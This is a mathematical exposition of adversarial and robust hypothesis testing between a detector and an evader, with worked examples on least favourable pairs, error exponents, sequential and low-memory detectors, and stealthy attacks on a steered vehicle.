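The theorem about α applies to evaders who move signals one at a time within a certain distance. An evader who chooses a whole distribution from a list can force the detector to randomise, even if the detector can use any rule. Suppose the signal has three possible values, a, b and c, with probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40% in normal conditions. The evader can either always send a, or send b and c equally often.

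The best of the eight deterministic rules have an average error of 50%, no better than never raising the alarm. Suppose instead that the detector always raises the alarm on b, never on c, and half the time on a. It then has 35% false alarms and misses half the evader's signals whichever distribution the evader picks, so its average error is 42.5%. In the second case, raising the alarm on b alone catches half the evader's signals, and b is rare in normal conditions. To catch half in the first case, the detector must raise the alarm on only half the a's, which no deterministic rule can do.

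Randomising can also help when the detector must choose between more than two classes. One example in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) has five equally common signals, each from a different class, arranged in a ring. The evader's budget allows it to make any signal look the same as either of its neighbours, but not the other two.

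A signal is safe if the detector names its class correctly wherever the evader may move it. Two neighbouring signals cannot both be safe, because the evader can move them to the same place. A deterministic detector can therefore make at most two of the five signals safe, and its worst-case error is 60%. A randomising detector can name each of the two neighbours with probability ½ at any place the evader could move both. It then identifies every signal correctly at least half the time, so its worst-case error is 50%.

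This cannot happen with only two classes. Signals conflict only if they belong to different classes, so the classes must alternate around a ring, which therefore has an even number of signals. The detector can make half of them safe by always naming the same class.

Randomising can also help in arrangements other than the ring. Suppose there are three equally common signals, and the evader can move any two of them to the same place, but not all three. A deterministic detector then protects only one signal, for an error of 67%, while a randomising detector again achieves 50%. The 2025 paper proves that for a finite set of signals, randomising can help only if the pattern of conflicts contains a ring of more than three signals, the complement of such a ring, or a group in which every pair conflicts but the whole group does not. The presence of one of these structures does not guarantee that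 randomising helps. The paper also shows that randomising can reduce the error by nearly 50 percentage points.

In both examples, the 50% limit applies to every possible detector. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the calculation of such limits from error rates to other losses, including cross-entropy, which neural-network classifiers are usually trained to minimise.

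## Equilibria built on a single hardest pair of distributions

Suppose the evader can give its signals any distribution close to a nominal P1, instead of only shifting their mean. The distribution of normal signals may also differ slightly from the detector's nominal P0, because of tampering or modeling error. The usual treatment assumes that a single opponent chooses both the distribution G0 of normal signals, from a set around P0, and the distribution G1 of the evader's signals, from a set around P1.

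The minimax theorems of the last section usually give such a game a value for each way of weighing false alarms against misses. For some sets, one pair of distributions, which statisticians call the least favourable pair, is the hardest to tell apart at every weighting and every number of observations. The detector's equilibrium rule is then the ordinary likelihood-ratio test for that pair.

### Three symbols and a saddle point

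Let the signal be one of three symbols. The opponent may change each nominal distribution by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, which means no event's probability may change by more than 0.1.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal normal distribution P0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Nominal evader distribution P1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Nominal likelihood ratio | 1/6 | 1 | 6 |
| Hardest normal distribution Q0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
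| Hardest evader distribution Q1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood ratio r = Q1/Q0 | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 |

The opponent moves a tenth of the normal signals from a to c, and a tenth of the evader's signals from c to a. If normal signals and evaders are equally common, the lowest possible average error from one observation is half the sum, over all symbols, of the smaller of each symbol's two probabilities. This error rises from 25% for the nominal pair to 35% for the hardest pair.

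A pair (Q0, Q1) is least favourable if, for every threshold t and every allowed G0 and G1,

Q0[r > t] ≥ G0[r > t]

Q1[r ≤ t] ≥ G1[r ≤ t]

where the brackets enclose an event and r is the pair's own likelihood ratio. So when a test compares r with t, no allowed normal distribution causes more false alarms than Q0, and no allowed evader distribution causes more misses than Q1. In the example, the event r > t can be {c} or {b, c}, apart from the trivial cases of every symbol and none. A budget of 0.1 can raise the normal probability of {c} from 0.1 to at most 0.2, and that of {b, c} from 0.4 to at most 0.5. Q0 reaches both limits. The calculation for Q1 is the mirror image.

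These inequalities imply that the pair and its likelihood-ratio test form a saddle point. Let the payoff be the miss rate plus t times the false-alarm rate. Let φ* be the rule that raises the alarm when r > t, raises no alarm when r < t, and raises the alarm with probability κ when r = t.

1. Under any allowed G0, the false-alarm rate of φ* is (1 − κ)G0[r > t] + κG0[r ≥ t].
2. The first inequality bounds G0[r > t] by Q0[r > t]. Applied to thresholds just below t, it also bounds G0[r ≥ t] by Q0[r ≥ t].
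3. G0 therefore causes no more false alarms than Q0. The same argument with the second inequality shows that G1 causes no more misses than Q1, so the opponent cannot gain by leaving the pair.
4. Against the pair, φ* is the likelihood-ratio test with threshold t. No other rule gives a lower payoff, so the detector cannot gain either.

A detector with a cap on false alarms, such as 5%, can use the same pair. It chooses t and κ so that the false alarm rate under Q0 exactly equals the cap. By step 3, the rate under every other allowed normal distribution is then no higher.

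With several observations, the detector multiplies their values of r. The first inequality makes it possible to generate one reading from G0 and one from Q0 with the same random number, so that the Q0 reading never has the smaller r. The product of the r values is then never smaller for the Q0 readings than for the G0 readings, so independent draws from Q0 remain the worst case for false alarms. Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021), in *Minimax Robust Detection*, stress that independence is a result, not an assumption. The opponent gains nothing from making the readings dependent, as long as each reading's distribution given the earlier ones stays in the allowed set.

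More data therefore reduces the error, but slowly. With ten observations, the average error in the example is 1.6% for the nominal pair and 12.0% for the hardest pair.

### Clipping the likelihood ratio

Huber found the hardest pair in 1965 for total variation and for a second kind of neighbourhood, called contamination. Under contamination, a fraction 1 − ε of the signals follows the nominal distribution and the opponent chooses the rest freely, so that G0 = (1 − ε)P0 + εH for any distribution H. The hardest pair is

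Q0(x) = (1 − ε)P0(x) where P1(x)/P0(x) < c″, and (1 − ε)P1(x)/c″ elsewhere

Q1(x) = (1 − ε)P1(x) where P1(x)/P0(x) > c′, and c′(1 − ε)P0(x) elsewhere

with c′ and c″ chosen so that the probabilities in each line add up to 1. Dividing the second line by the first gives the nominal likelihood ratio, except that it never falls below c′ or rises above c″.

The first inequality holds for thresholds c′ ≤ t < c″ because Q0 equals (1 − ε)P0 wherever r ≤ t, so Q0[r > t] = (1 − ε)P0[r > t] + ε. Any contaminated G0 gives this event probability (1 − ε)P0[r > t] + εH[r > t], which is no larger because H[r > t] ≤ 1. For any other t, the event contains every signal or none, so the two probabilities are equal.

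Clipping matters most when the nominal ratio can take extreme values, as in the earlier example of N(0,1) against N(2,1). If ε is 10%, the limits are just over ¼ and just under 4, so readings above 1.69 count as 1.69 and readings below 0.31 count as 0.31. Suppose nine readings are 2 and one is −9. Without clipping, each of the nine has a ratio of e² and the last has a ratio of e⁻²⁰. The product is e⁻², so the one low reading outweighs the other nine. With clipping, the product is about 60,000 in favour of an evader.

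In the hardest pair, the contaminated readings fall in the ordinary range, although that example might suggest that the best attack uses outliers. Fauß and colleagues explain that the most misleading signals are those that look like clean data from the other hypothesis. They compare this to a defective sensor that gives readings close to a slightly wrong value, which is easy to overlook in data that seem clean.

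For total variation neighbourhoods, the clipped ratio has the same form but different limits. Gül (2026), in *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing*, derives them for a radius ε0 around P0 and a possibly different radius ε1 around P1. The lower limit c′ and the upper limit c″ solve

Σ (c′P0(x) − P1(x)) = ε1 + ε0c′, summed where P1(x)/P0(x) < c′

Σ (P1(x) − c″P0(x)) = ε1 + ε0c″, summed where P1(x)/P0(x) > c″

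With three symbols and both radii at 0.1, these become 0.6c′ − 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.1c′ and 0.6 − 0.1c″ = 0.1 + 0.1c″, so c′ = 0.4 and c″ = 2.5. If the detector knows the normal distribution exactly, then ε0 = 0, the limits widen to ⅓ and 5, and the error falls from 35% to 30%.

Contamination is the weaker attack for the same ε because the opponent cannot choose which nominal signals to replace. Ten per cent contamination on both sides raises the error in the three-symbol example to 32.5%.

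If the budget is large enough for the two sets to overlap, the opponent can give the data the same distribution under both hypotheses, and the detector can do no better than guess. In the three-symbol example, this happens at a total variation radius of 0.25 or at one-third contamination. Fauß and colleagues call this threshold the breakdown point. It depends on how far apart the nominal distributions are, so a better test cannot raise it.

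### Capacities

Huber and Volker Strassen found the general principle behind these solutions in 1973. For each event A, let v0(A) be the highest probability that any allowed normal distribution gives it, and define v1(A) in the same way for the evader. These functions are not probabilities. In the three-symbol example, v0 is 0.7 for a, 0.4 for b and 0.2 for c, which adds up to 1.3. Such a function is a 2-alternating capacity if, besides some continuity conditions, it satisfies

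v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B)

This has the same form as the inequality for worst-case errors that Pydi and Jog used. Huber and Strassen proved that a least favourable pair exists if v0 and v1 are both 2-alternating capacities and each set contains every distribution that stays within its bounds.

If the detector raises the alarm on A, its worst-case payoff is t·v0(A) + v1(not A). Because of the inequality, the best alarm regions for different thresholds t can be nested, so that raising t only removes signals from the region. The threshold at which a signal drops out is its value of r. The inequality also ensures that a single distribution, Q0, reaches the maximum v0 on all the nested regions at once. The same argument gives Q1.

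The last section's game has no single hardest pair, because the hardest mixture depends on how the two errors are weighted. In that game, the evader mixes a plan that always sends a with one that sends b and c equally often. If both errors count equally, the hardest mixture sends a 50% of the time. If a false alarm counts 1.25 times as much as a miss, it sends a 62.5% of the time. The game has an equilibrium for each weighting, but the detector has to solve the game again whenever the weighting changes.

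Checking the two inequalities can be awkward because r depends on the pair under test. Huber and Strassen showed that a least favourable pair also minimises every f-divergence, a measure of the form Σ f(G1(x)/G0(x))G0(x) with f convex. *Old Bands, New Tracks* (Michael Fauß and Abdelhak Zoubir, 2015) proposes an easier condition to use, which is that the pair must maximise Σ min(G0(x), λG1(x)) for every λ. This sum is the lowest weighted error that any rule can achieve against G0 and G1. Maximising all these sums is equivalent to minimising every f-divergence because every smooth f-divergence is a weighted combination of such sums, up to constants.

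None of this extends to three or more hypotheses. Making the first two distributions more alike can make the first and third easier to tell apart, so the hardest combination of distributions depends on which mistake matters most. *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Joint Detection and Estimation* (2026) likewise finds no condition as strong as Huber and Strassen's for a detector that must also estimate a quantity.

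### Flattening the middle instead of the ends

Contamination lets the opponent send anything, but only rarely. Levy (2007), in *Robust hypothesis testing with a relative entropy tolerance*, instead limits the relative entropy, Σ G(x) ln(G(x)/P(x)), between the opponent's distribution G and the nominal distribution P. This heavily penalises the opponent for making a rare signal common. Levy argues that this constraint suits models built from physical principles with a few estimated parameters, whereas contamination suits raw data with outliers.

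He solves the game for one observation and equal weights, assuming the nominal likelihood ratio L increases with the signal and the two nominal distributions are mirror images. The opponent's best normal distribution against a rule φ is proportional to P0(x)exp(αφ(x)), which shifts probability towards signals that raise the alarm. Its best evader distribution is proportional to P1(x)exp(α(1 − φ(x))). The constant α depends on the budget.

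The detector will randomise only where these two distributions are equal, since elsewhere one decision is strictly better. Setting them equal gives

φ(x) = ½ + ln L(x) / (2α)

As L goes from e^−α to e^α, the alarm probability rises from 0 to 1 and the likelihood ratio of the hardest pair stays at exactly 1. That ratio is L divided by e^α above this range and L multiplied by e^α below it, so strong evidence is weakened but not capped.

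For N(0,1) against N(2,1) and a budget of 0.1, the flat stretch runs from about 0.39 to 1.61, and the worst-case error is about 32.5%, compared with 15.9% when both distributions are nominal. If the opponent only moved the means towards each other, it could move each by 0.45 with the same budget, and the error would be 29%.

The detector cannot break ties in the flat stretch arbitrarily. Against the hardest pair, every choice there is equally good, but a fixed choice would give the opponent a better attack. Fauß and colleagues plot a related test in which the false-alarm rate jumps from about 12.5% to about 50.7% if the detector raises the alarm when the ratio is exactly 1. They treat such a large jump as a warning that the designer has made the allowed sets too big.

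### Exact at every sample size, or only in the limit

Levy's pair is the hardest only for one observation and one threshold, because under a relative-entropy budget the worst distribution can depend on the alarm region. In the three-symbol example, the opponent makes c as likely as possible by taking probability from a and b in proportion, which leaves a twice as likely as b. It makes {b, c} as likely as possible by raising b and c in proportion, which leaves b three times as likely as c. Only P0 has both ratios, so no distorted distribution is worst for both alarm regions. Under a total-variation budget, moving probability 0.1 from a to c is the best attack on both.

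The graded alarm probabilities don't extend to several observations either. A detector that multiplies likelihood ratios gets a factor of 1 from every reading in the flat stretch, so the product doesn't depend on where in the stretch those readings fell.

What remains is a guarantee for large samples. When the detector sees n independent observations, its error shrinks roughly like ρⁿ, where ρ is the smallest value over u between 0 and 1 of

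D_u = Σ G1(x)^u G0(x)^(1−u)

The error exponent is −ln ρ. A test is asymptotically minimax if it achieves the best exponent the detector can guarantee. Gül finds such a test by maximising D_u over the allowed pairs and then minimising over u. In the three-symbol example with total variation, ρ rises from 0.79 for the nominal pair to 0.93 for the hardest pair, so the detector needs about 3.4 times as many observations for the same reliability.

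Gül proves how the two kinds of test are related. A pair that satisfies the inequalities for a single observation satisfies them for every sample size. It also minimises every f-divergence, so it maximises D_u for every u and therefore solves the asymptotic problem. If the asymptotic problem has a unique hardest pair, any exact test that exists must use that pair.

As a practical check, the designer can compute the hardest pair for several values of u. If the pair changes, no exact test exists. Gül tried this on sets defined by limits on a signal's mean and mean square, and on sets defined by limits on the probability of certain intervals. In both cases the pair changed with u, so those sets have only an asymptotic solution. The results for contamination, total variation and relative entropy are below.

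| Allowed distributions | What happens to the likelihood ratio | Is one pair hardest at every sample size? |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Clipped at both ends | Yes |
| Total variation | Clipped at both ends | Yes |
| Relative entropy (one observation) | Flattened to 1 in the middle | No; only an asymptotic solution |

An asymptotic guarantee is much weaker than an exact one. It describes how fast errors shrink but does not limit the error after, say, twenty observations. Fauß and colleagues warn that designers who read "asymptotically optimal" as "close to optimal" can get a false sense of security.

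### When the detector has only data

All these solutions start from known nominal distributions, but a detector may have only a few dozen recorded signals of each kind. Almost no value appears in both sets of records, so if the detector treats each set as the whole distribution, almost every likelihood ratio is zero or infinite. Xie, Gao and Xie (2021) point out in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* that Huber's pair then gives no useful test.

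The opponent's budget can be a limit on Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. The opponent can then put signals where the detector has no records, but the more signals it moves, the closer they must stay to existing records. The set of distributions within this budget is infinite-dimensional, but the search for a hardest pair can be restricted to distributions on the recorded points. This is because the opponent gains only where the two distributions overlap. To make a piece of probability from each overlap, the opponent can move one piece to the other's starting point, and by the triangle inequality, moving both to a point in between never does better.

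The remaining unknowns are how much probability moves from each recorded point to every other. The opponent maximises the total overlap subject to linear limits on transport cost, which is a finite convex program that standard software can solve. Once the designer has computed the distances between points, the size of the program does not depend on the signal's dimension.

One example has one normal record at −2, evader records at 1 and 3, and a budget of 1 for each distribution. The resulting test never raises the alarm at −2, raises it 60% of the time at 1, and always raises it at 3. The alarm probability increases by 20 percentage points per unit of distance, so an opponent with a budget of 1 can add at most 20 points to either error by moving signals among these points. False alarms rise from 0 to at most 20% and misses from 20% to at most 40%, so the average of the two errors is at most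 30%. If the middle record were at 2, the alarm probability there would be 80%.

For several observations, Xie and colleagues average the single-observation decisions and go with the majority. They prove an upper bound on the error of this vote but do not prove that it is the best test. The bound shrinks with more observations if the two worst-case error rates add up to less than ½. In the example just given they add up to 0.6, so the bound doesn't help.

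Choosing the budget is harder. Xie and colleagues recommend a budget that shrinks like n^(−1/d) for n records in d dimensions, so halving it takes four times as many records in two dimensions and about a thousand times as many in ten.

### Watching until the evidence is strong enough

Many detectors don't fix the number of observations in advance. Huber's 1965 paper also covers sequential tests, which keep sampling until the product of clipped ratios is high or low enough to decide. *Minimax Optimal Sequential Hypothesis Tests for Markov Processes* (2018) derives exact minimax sequential tests without using capacities, and Fauß and colleagues note that the method also works for more than two hypotheses.

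A monitoring system often needs only to raise an alarm, and can keep watching otherwise. In the three-symbol example, suppose it starts with a score of 1 and multiplies the score by 0.4, 1 or 2.5 after each a, b or c. Under Q0 the average factor is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1, and under every other allowed normal distribution it is 1 or less, so the score does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, so a detector that raises the alarm at 100 has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, however long it watches.

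The detector catches an evader sooner when the average logarithm of the factor is larger. Under Q1, the worst case, the average is 0.27 and the score needs about 17 observations to reach 100. Under P1, the nominal case, it is 0.46 and the score needs about 10. If an evader instead sends b 80% of the time and a and c 10% each, the traffic looks nothing like normal traffic, but it is not close to P1 either. The average logarithm is then zero, so the score has no tendency to rise.

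Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, design a test that adapts to the evader it faces. They keep the total variation ball around P0 and let the evader use any distribution outside it. Before each observation, the detector estimates the evader's distribution from the symbols seen so far. It then forms the next factor by clipping the ratio of this estimate to P0 at limits that keep the factor's average at or below 1 for every allowed normal distribution. The false-alarm guarantee holds even if the estimate is poor, because the detector fixes each factor before seeing the next symbol.

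If the detector knew the distribution of the evader who mostly sends b, the best factors would be 0.2 for a, 2 for b and 1 for c. Their logarithm would average 0.39, so the score would reach 100 in about 12 observations. The real detector has to learn the distribution. Saha and Ramdas prove that, with d symbols and n observations, learning lowers the expected logarithm of the score by at most the logarithm of the binomial coefficient "n + d − 1 choose d − 1". With the three symbols here, the expected logarithm must therefore exceed the logarithm of 100 by the 27th observation.

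The loss from learning grows only logarithmically with n, so it becomes negligible when the detector demands very strong evidence. Saha and Ramdas prove that the expected time to an alarm then approaches that of a detector who knew the evader's distribution from the start. They add a second score for evaders who are barely outside the normal range, and average the two scores. These speed results assume a finite set of symbols and an evader who draws every observation independently from the same distribution.

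## Evaders who react to earlier observations

An adaptive evader sees each observation before choosing the distribution of the next one from an allowed set Q. As in the last section, the same opponent may also choose the distributions of normal signals from a set P. This opponent gains nothing by reacting to the data if the two sets have a least favourable pair, but many sets have none, so we need a more general result.

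Most of this section uses one small example. Each observation is a 1 or a 0, where a 1 might mean that someone has logged in to an account from an unfamiliar device. The probability of a 1 is between 0.1 and 0.3 in normal conditions and between 0.6 and 0.9 when an evader is present. The opponent can choose a different probability within the range for each observation.

### How fast the errors shrink

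The relative entropy from the last section, now written in bits, is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x))

The relative entropy D(p‖q) measures the average evidence per observation for p over q when the data come from p. Suppose p gives a 1 with probability 0.3 and q gives a 1 with probability 0.6. A 1 is half as likely under p as under q, so it counts as −1 bit. A 0 is 1.75 times as likely, so it counts as 0.807 bits. The average is 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 0.807 = 0.265 bits. Relative entropy is not symmetric, and D(q‖p) is 0.277 bits.

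The Chernoff–Stein lemma connects this number to error rates. If the detector knows both distributions and has a fixed cap on false alarms, its lowest possible miss rate shrinks roughly like 2 to the power −nD(p‖q) as the number of observations n grows, so D(p‖q) is the error exponent. At 0.265 bits, about every four more observations halve the miss rate. The exponent is the same whether the cap is 1% or 5%. If the detector caps misses instead, the exponent for false alarms is D(q‖p).

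*Adversarial hypothesis testing and a quantum Stein's Lemma for restricted measurements* (Brandão, Harrow and colleagues, 2013) extends the lemma to adaptive opponents. The result holds when the number of possible observations is finite and the sets P and Q are convex and include their boundaries. The best exponent the detector can guarantee is the smallest value of D(p‖q) over p in P and q in Q, provided that this value is finite. In the example, the closest pair is 0.3 and 0.6, so the exponent is 0.265 bits.

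An opponent who ignores the data and always uses the closest pair already limits the detector to this exponent, so reacting to the data cannot make the errors shrink more slowly.

### Why reacting does not help

To prove this, Brandão and colleagues give the detector a simple test. Let p* and q* be the closest pair. The detector starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by p*(x)/q*(x) after each observation x. This factor is the inverse of the likelihood ratio, so a high score is evidence of normal conditions. After n observations, the detector reports "normal" if the score is at least 2^(n(D − δ)), where D is D(p*‖q*) and δ is a small margin. Otherwise it raises the alarm.

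In the example, a 1 halves the score and a 0 multiplies it by 1.75. If the evader sends a 1 with probability s, the average factor is 0.5s + 1.75(1 − s). This equals 1 when s is 0.6 and falls to 0.625 when s is 0.9. The same limit holds in general. For every q in Q,

Σ q(x) p*(x)/q*(x) ≤ 1

To see why, we can mix a small amount λ of q into q*. The mixture is still in Q because Q is convex, so it cannot be closer to p* than q* is. The relative entropy therefore cannot fall as λ increases from zero. Its rate of change at λ = 0 is a positive constant times (1 minus the sum above), so the sum cannot exceed 1.

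The inequality covers one observation, but it extends to a whole sequence:

1. The score starts at 1. Whichever distribution the evader picks first, the expected score after one observation is at most 1.
2. Before each later observation, the evader looks at the data so far and picks some q in Q. The current score is by then a known number, and the next factor averages at most 1. The expected new score is therefore no higher than the current one.
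3. This holds for every possible history, so it also holds on average over all histories. The expected score after n observations is at most 1.
4. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 reaches a level T with probability at most 1/T. The evader therefore escapes detection with probability at most 2 to the power −n(D − δ).

An evader who reacts to earlier observations is like a gambler who can switch tables after every bet in a casino where no table offers favourable odds. The gambler's expected winnings cannot be positive under any switching strategy, although switching can change when the wins and losses come.

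Bounding the false-alarm rate requires a second inequality. For every p in P, the logarithm of the factor averages at least D. In the example, the average is 0.265 bits if the probability of a 1 is 0.3, and 0.627 bits if it is 0.1. In normal conditions, the logarithm of the score therefore rises by at least nD on average, while its random fluctuations grow only like the square root of n. The probability that it falls more than δn below nD goes to zero, so the test meets any cap on false alarms once n is large enough. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, the exponent can be arbitrarily close to D.

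The proof fails if Q is not convex, as with the earlier evader who tried to pass off a 90% coin or a 10% coin as fair. The detector's exponent is 0.737 bits per toss if that evader must use the same coin throughout, but zero if it can pick a coin at random before every toss. The inequality does not hold because a score built for the 90% coin has an average factor of 4.6 when the evader uses the 10% coin.

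The remedy is to add all the blends to the set before looking for the closest pair. *On the error exponents of binary state discrimination with composite hypotheses* (2020) shows that an evader can reproduce any sequence drawn from the blends by switching at random between its original distributions, without seeing the data.

Brandão and colleagues also prove a version for detectors that minimise the sum of the two error rates. The exponent is again that of the hardest fixed pair, now measured by −log₂ρ, where ρ is the quantity that governed large samples in the last section. For 0.3 against 0.6, the exponent is 0.069 bits. This is about a quarter of the earlier figures because both errors must now shrink together.

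Their interest in the problem came from quantum physics. When particles are entangled, measuring some of them can change the state of the others, much as an adaptive evader changes its next distribution after seeing the last result. They show that, for certain kinds of measurement, entanglement harms a test no more than such an evader could. *Composite Classical and Quantum Channel Discrimination* (2023) builds on the same theorem to study how well a tester can tell noisy communication channels apart.

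### When the detector decides when to stop

A detector that can keep watching until the evidence is clear avoids most of this tradeoff between the two errors. *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* quantifies the gain against an adaptive opponent. The detector keeps running totals of the evidence for normal conditions and for an evader, and stops when either total reaches its threshold. In general, the two totals use different pairs of distributions, because the pair with the smallest D(p‖q) may not have the smallest D(q‖p). In the example, 0.3 and 0.6 are closest in both directions, so the detector needs only one total, which rises by 1 bit after a 1 and falls by 0.807 bits after a 0.

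Suppose the detector raises the alarm at +10 bits and reports "normal" at −10 bits. The step-by-step argument above still holds when the stopping time depends on the data, so each error rate is at most 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The total moves an average of at least 0.265 bits per observation towards the correct threshold. Allowing for overshoot, the test takes at most 41 observations on average, whatever the opponent does. A test with a fixed number of observations needs about 100 for the same reliability.

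To define exponents for tests of variable length, the paper divides the number of bits of reliability by the expected number of observations. The false-alarm exponent E₀ uses the expected length in normal conditions, and the miss exponent E₁ uses the expected length when an evader is present, each in the worst case. The detector can achieve a pair of exponents, or come arbitrarily close to it, exactly when

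E₀E₁ ≤ D(q₁‖p₁) D(p₀‖q₀)

where p₀ and q₀ are the closest pair for D(p‖q), and p₁ and q₁ are the closest pair for D(q‖p). In the example, the limit is 0.277 × 0.265 = 0.073.

The limit is on the product of E₀ and E₁ because each threshold affects the error rate in one kind of run and the length of the other kind. Raising the alarm threshold from 10 bits to 20 makes false alarms far rarer, but normal runs take about as long as before because they usually end at the other threshold. E₀ therefore doubles to 0.53. Runs with an evader take twice as long and are no less likely to end in a miss, so E₁ halves to 0.14.

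The tradeoff disappears if the detector must finish within n observations with high probability, and the exponents are measured per n. A single test can then approach both limits at once, 0.277 bits for false alarms and 0.265 for misses. With exactly n observations, a test that treats both errors equally achieves only 0.069 for each. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from letting the detector continue in the few cases where the evidence is still unclear.

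### Detectors with little memory

A running total takes memory, and a small device monitoring a long stream of data may have very little. Managoli and Prabhakaran study a detector with S memory states, which the opponent can see. Each state has a fixed verdict. A fixed rule, possibly randomized, determines how the detector moves between states after each observation. The error is the long-run share of time that the detector gives the wrong verdict, under whichever hypothesis makes that share larger.

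This error does not go to zero however long the detector watches, because a run of misleading observations can always carry it from one verdict to the other. Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover had already solved the problem for two known distributions. The lowest error is

1 / (1 + γ^((S−1)/2))

where γ is the largest value of q(x)/p(x) times the largest value of p(x)/q(x). For 0.3 against 0.6, γ = 2 × 1.75 = 3.5. With five states, the error is 1/(1 + 12.25), or about 7.5%.

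Their detector has its states in a row and moves one step right after a 1 and one step left after a 0. It reports "normal" in the leftmost state and raises the alarm in the rightmost. It very rarely leaves these end states, so it spends almost all its time in one of them. To get from one end to the other, it must take four more steps toward the far end than away from it.

If the detector left both ends equally readily, the odds would favour the left end by (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, in normal conditions, but the right end by only (0.6/0.4)⁴, or about 5 to 1, with an evader. Making the right end 2.4 times as hard to leave brings the odds to 12.25 to 1 in both cases. The error approaches 7.5% as the detector leaves the ends less often.

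Managoli and Prabhakaran prove that an adaptive opponent cannot do better than this in the example. Probabilities below 0.3 or above 0.6 only push the detector towards the correct end. For general convex sets, they take the smallest γ over all pairs and show that the best error lies between

1 / (1 + γ^((S−1)/2)) and 1 / (1 + √(Cγ^(S−2)))

where C is a number between 1 and γ that also depends on the sets. Because C is at least 1, their detector with S + 1 states does at least as well as the lower bound for S states. The uncertainty is therefore worth at most one state of memory. The two bounds coincide if the sets have a least favourable pair, or even a weaker kind of pair that is hardest only for the most telling observations on each side.

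Reacting can help the opponent when the detector has little memory, as one of their examples shows. Under one hypothesis, the symbols a, b and c are equally likely. Under the other, the opponent can choose any blend of the distributions (0, ¼, ¾) and (½, 0, ½). γ is 4 and C is 3. A detector with two states can hold the error to 33.3% if the opponent must keep to one blend, but only to 36.6% if the opponent can change the blend according to the detector's current state. While the detector is in the wrong state, it relies mainly on a c to correct it, so the opponent chooses the distribution in which c is rarest.

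Randomness also helps the detector. In the 0.3 against 0.6 example, each extra state eventually divides the error by 1.87 if the detector can randomise. Without randomness, the factor is at most 1.68. A known design, which waits for a long enough run of 0s or 1s and then makes a permanent decision, achieves a factor of 1.36. If the rule may change over time, however, three states are enough to make the error arbitrarily small when both distributions are known.

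### An attacker who can steer

The vehicle game of Tanaka and colleagues, with its constant drift and its test of the final position, has an exact solution. Let x be the vehicle's deviation from its route, which is dangerous if it exceeds Td at the final time T. Let c be the attack's required probability of success, ε the cap on false alarms and Φ the cumulative distribution function of N(0,1). The equilibrium is then

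drift = Φ⁻¹(c)/√T + d

alarm if x(T) > √T Φ⁻¹(1 − ε)

miss rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) − Φ⁻¹(c) − √T d)

The detector's rule is a Neyman–Pearson test for constant drift. For a drift of θ, the likelihood ratio of the whole path is exp(θx(T) − θ²T/2), which depends only on the final position, x(T). If T = 1, d = 1.5, c = 95% and ε = 5%, the attacker uses a drift of 3.14, the detector raises the alarm when x(T) exceeds 1.645, and 6.7% of attacks go undetected.

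This equilibrium holds only if the attacker fixes its drift in advance. Tanaka and colleagues show that an attacker who can see the vehicle's position, x, and adjust the drift in response will always succeed without being detected. The attacker aims for 1.6, which is between 1.5, where the danger begins, and 1.645, where the alarm begins. At time t, it sets the drift to (1.6 − x)/(1 − t), the speed needed to cover the remaining distance in the remaining time, so the vehicle always ends at 1.6.

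The theorem of Brandão and colleagues does not rule this out, because it applies to an evader that must choose from the same set at every step, whatever has happened so far. The vehicle's attacker only has to meet a requirement on the final position. With feedback, it can use a large drift on some paths and almost none on others, which enlarges the set of path distributions it can produce.

Aiming for 1.6 is not part of an equilibrium either, since a detector that expected it could raise the alarm only there, with almost no false alarms. Tanaka and colleagues write that they do not know the equilibrium strategies for an attacker with feedback. Their detector is not allowed to randomise, but randomising would limit how often an attacker escapes detection. Suppose the detector raises the alarm 74% of the time when the vehicle ends beyond 1.5. Normal vehicles end there 6.7% of the time, so the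 false-alarm rate is 4.9%. Any attacker that gets there at least 95% of the time is caught at least 70% of the time, however it steers.

### Short records and shrinking attacks

Miss rates estimated from the exponent alone can be badly wrong for short records. In the 0.3 against 0.6 example with a 5% cap on false alarms, the estimate after 20 observations is 2.5%, but the true rate is about 12.5%. After 50 observations, the estimate is 0.01% and the true rate is about 0.3%.

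Volker Strassen found the main correction. If σ is the standard deviation of the evidence from one observation and z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the cap (1.645 for 5%), then

log₂(miss rate) ≈ −nD + √n σz − ½ log₂ n

up to an error that stays bounded as n grows. The second term is there because the detector must tolerate unlucky runs of normal data. With 50 observations, the first term is −13.3 bits and the second is +9.6, so most of the apparent reliability disappears. The formula gives a miss rate of 1.1%, which is too high but much closer than 0.01%.

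The correction breaks down under very strict caps. *Finite-sample expansions for the optimal error probability in asymmetric binary hypothesis testing* (Lungu and Kontoyiannis, 2024) compares several approximations for a test between probabilities of 0.6 and 0.25 with 50 observations. As the cap on one error tightens from 1.6% to 0.006%, the true value of the other rises from 0.1% to 9.8%. The exponent alone gives one in a million at every cap. At the strictest cap, Strassen's formula gives 84, though a probability cannot exceed 1. The paper's own approximation, which treats the cap as shrinking exponentially too, gives 8.3%.

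The vehicle game has the same problem. An estimate from relative entropy alone would put the miss rate in the numerical example at 0.7%, a tenth of the true figure. Tanaka and colleagues warn that relative entropy may be an inaccurate measure of stealth at moderate lengths. Relative entropy remains in use because the alternatives are hard to compute. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) uses it for nonlinear systems because the exact error rates for a given attack are generally too hard to compute.

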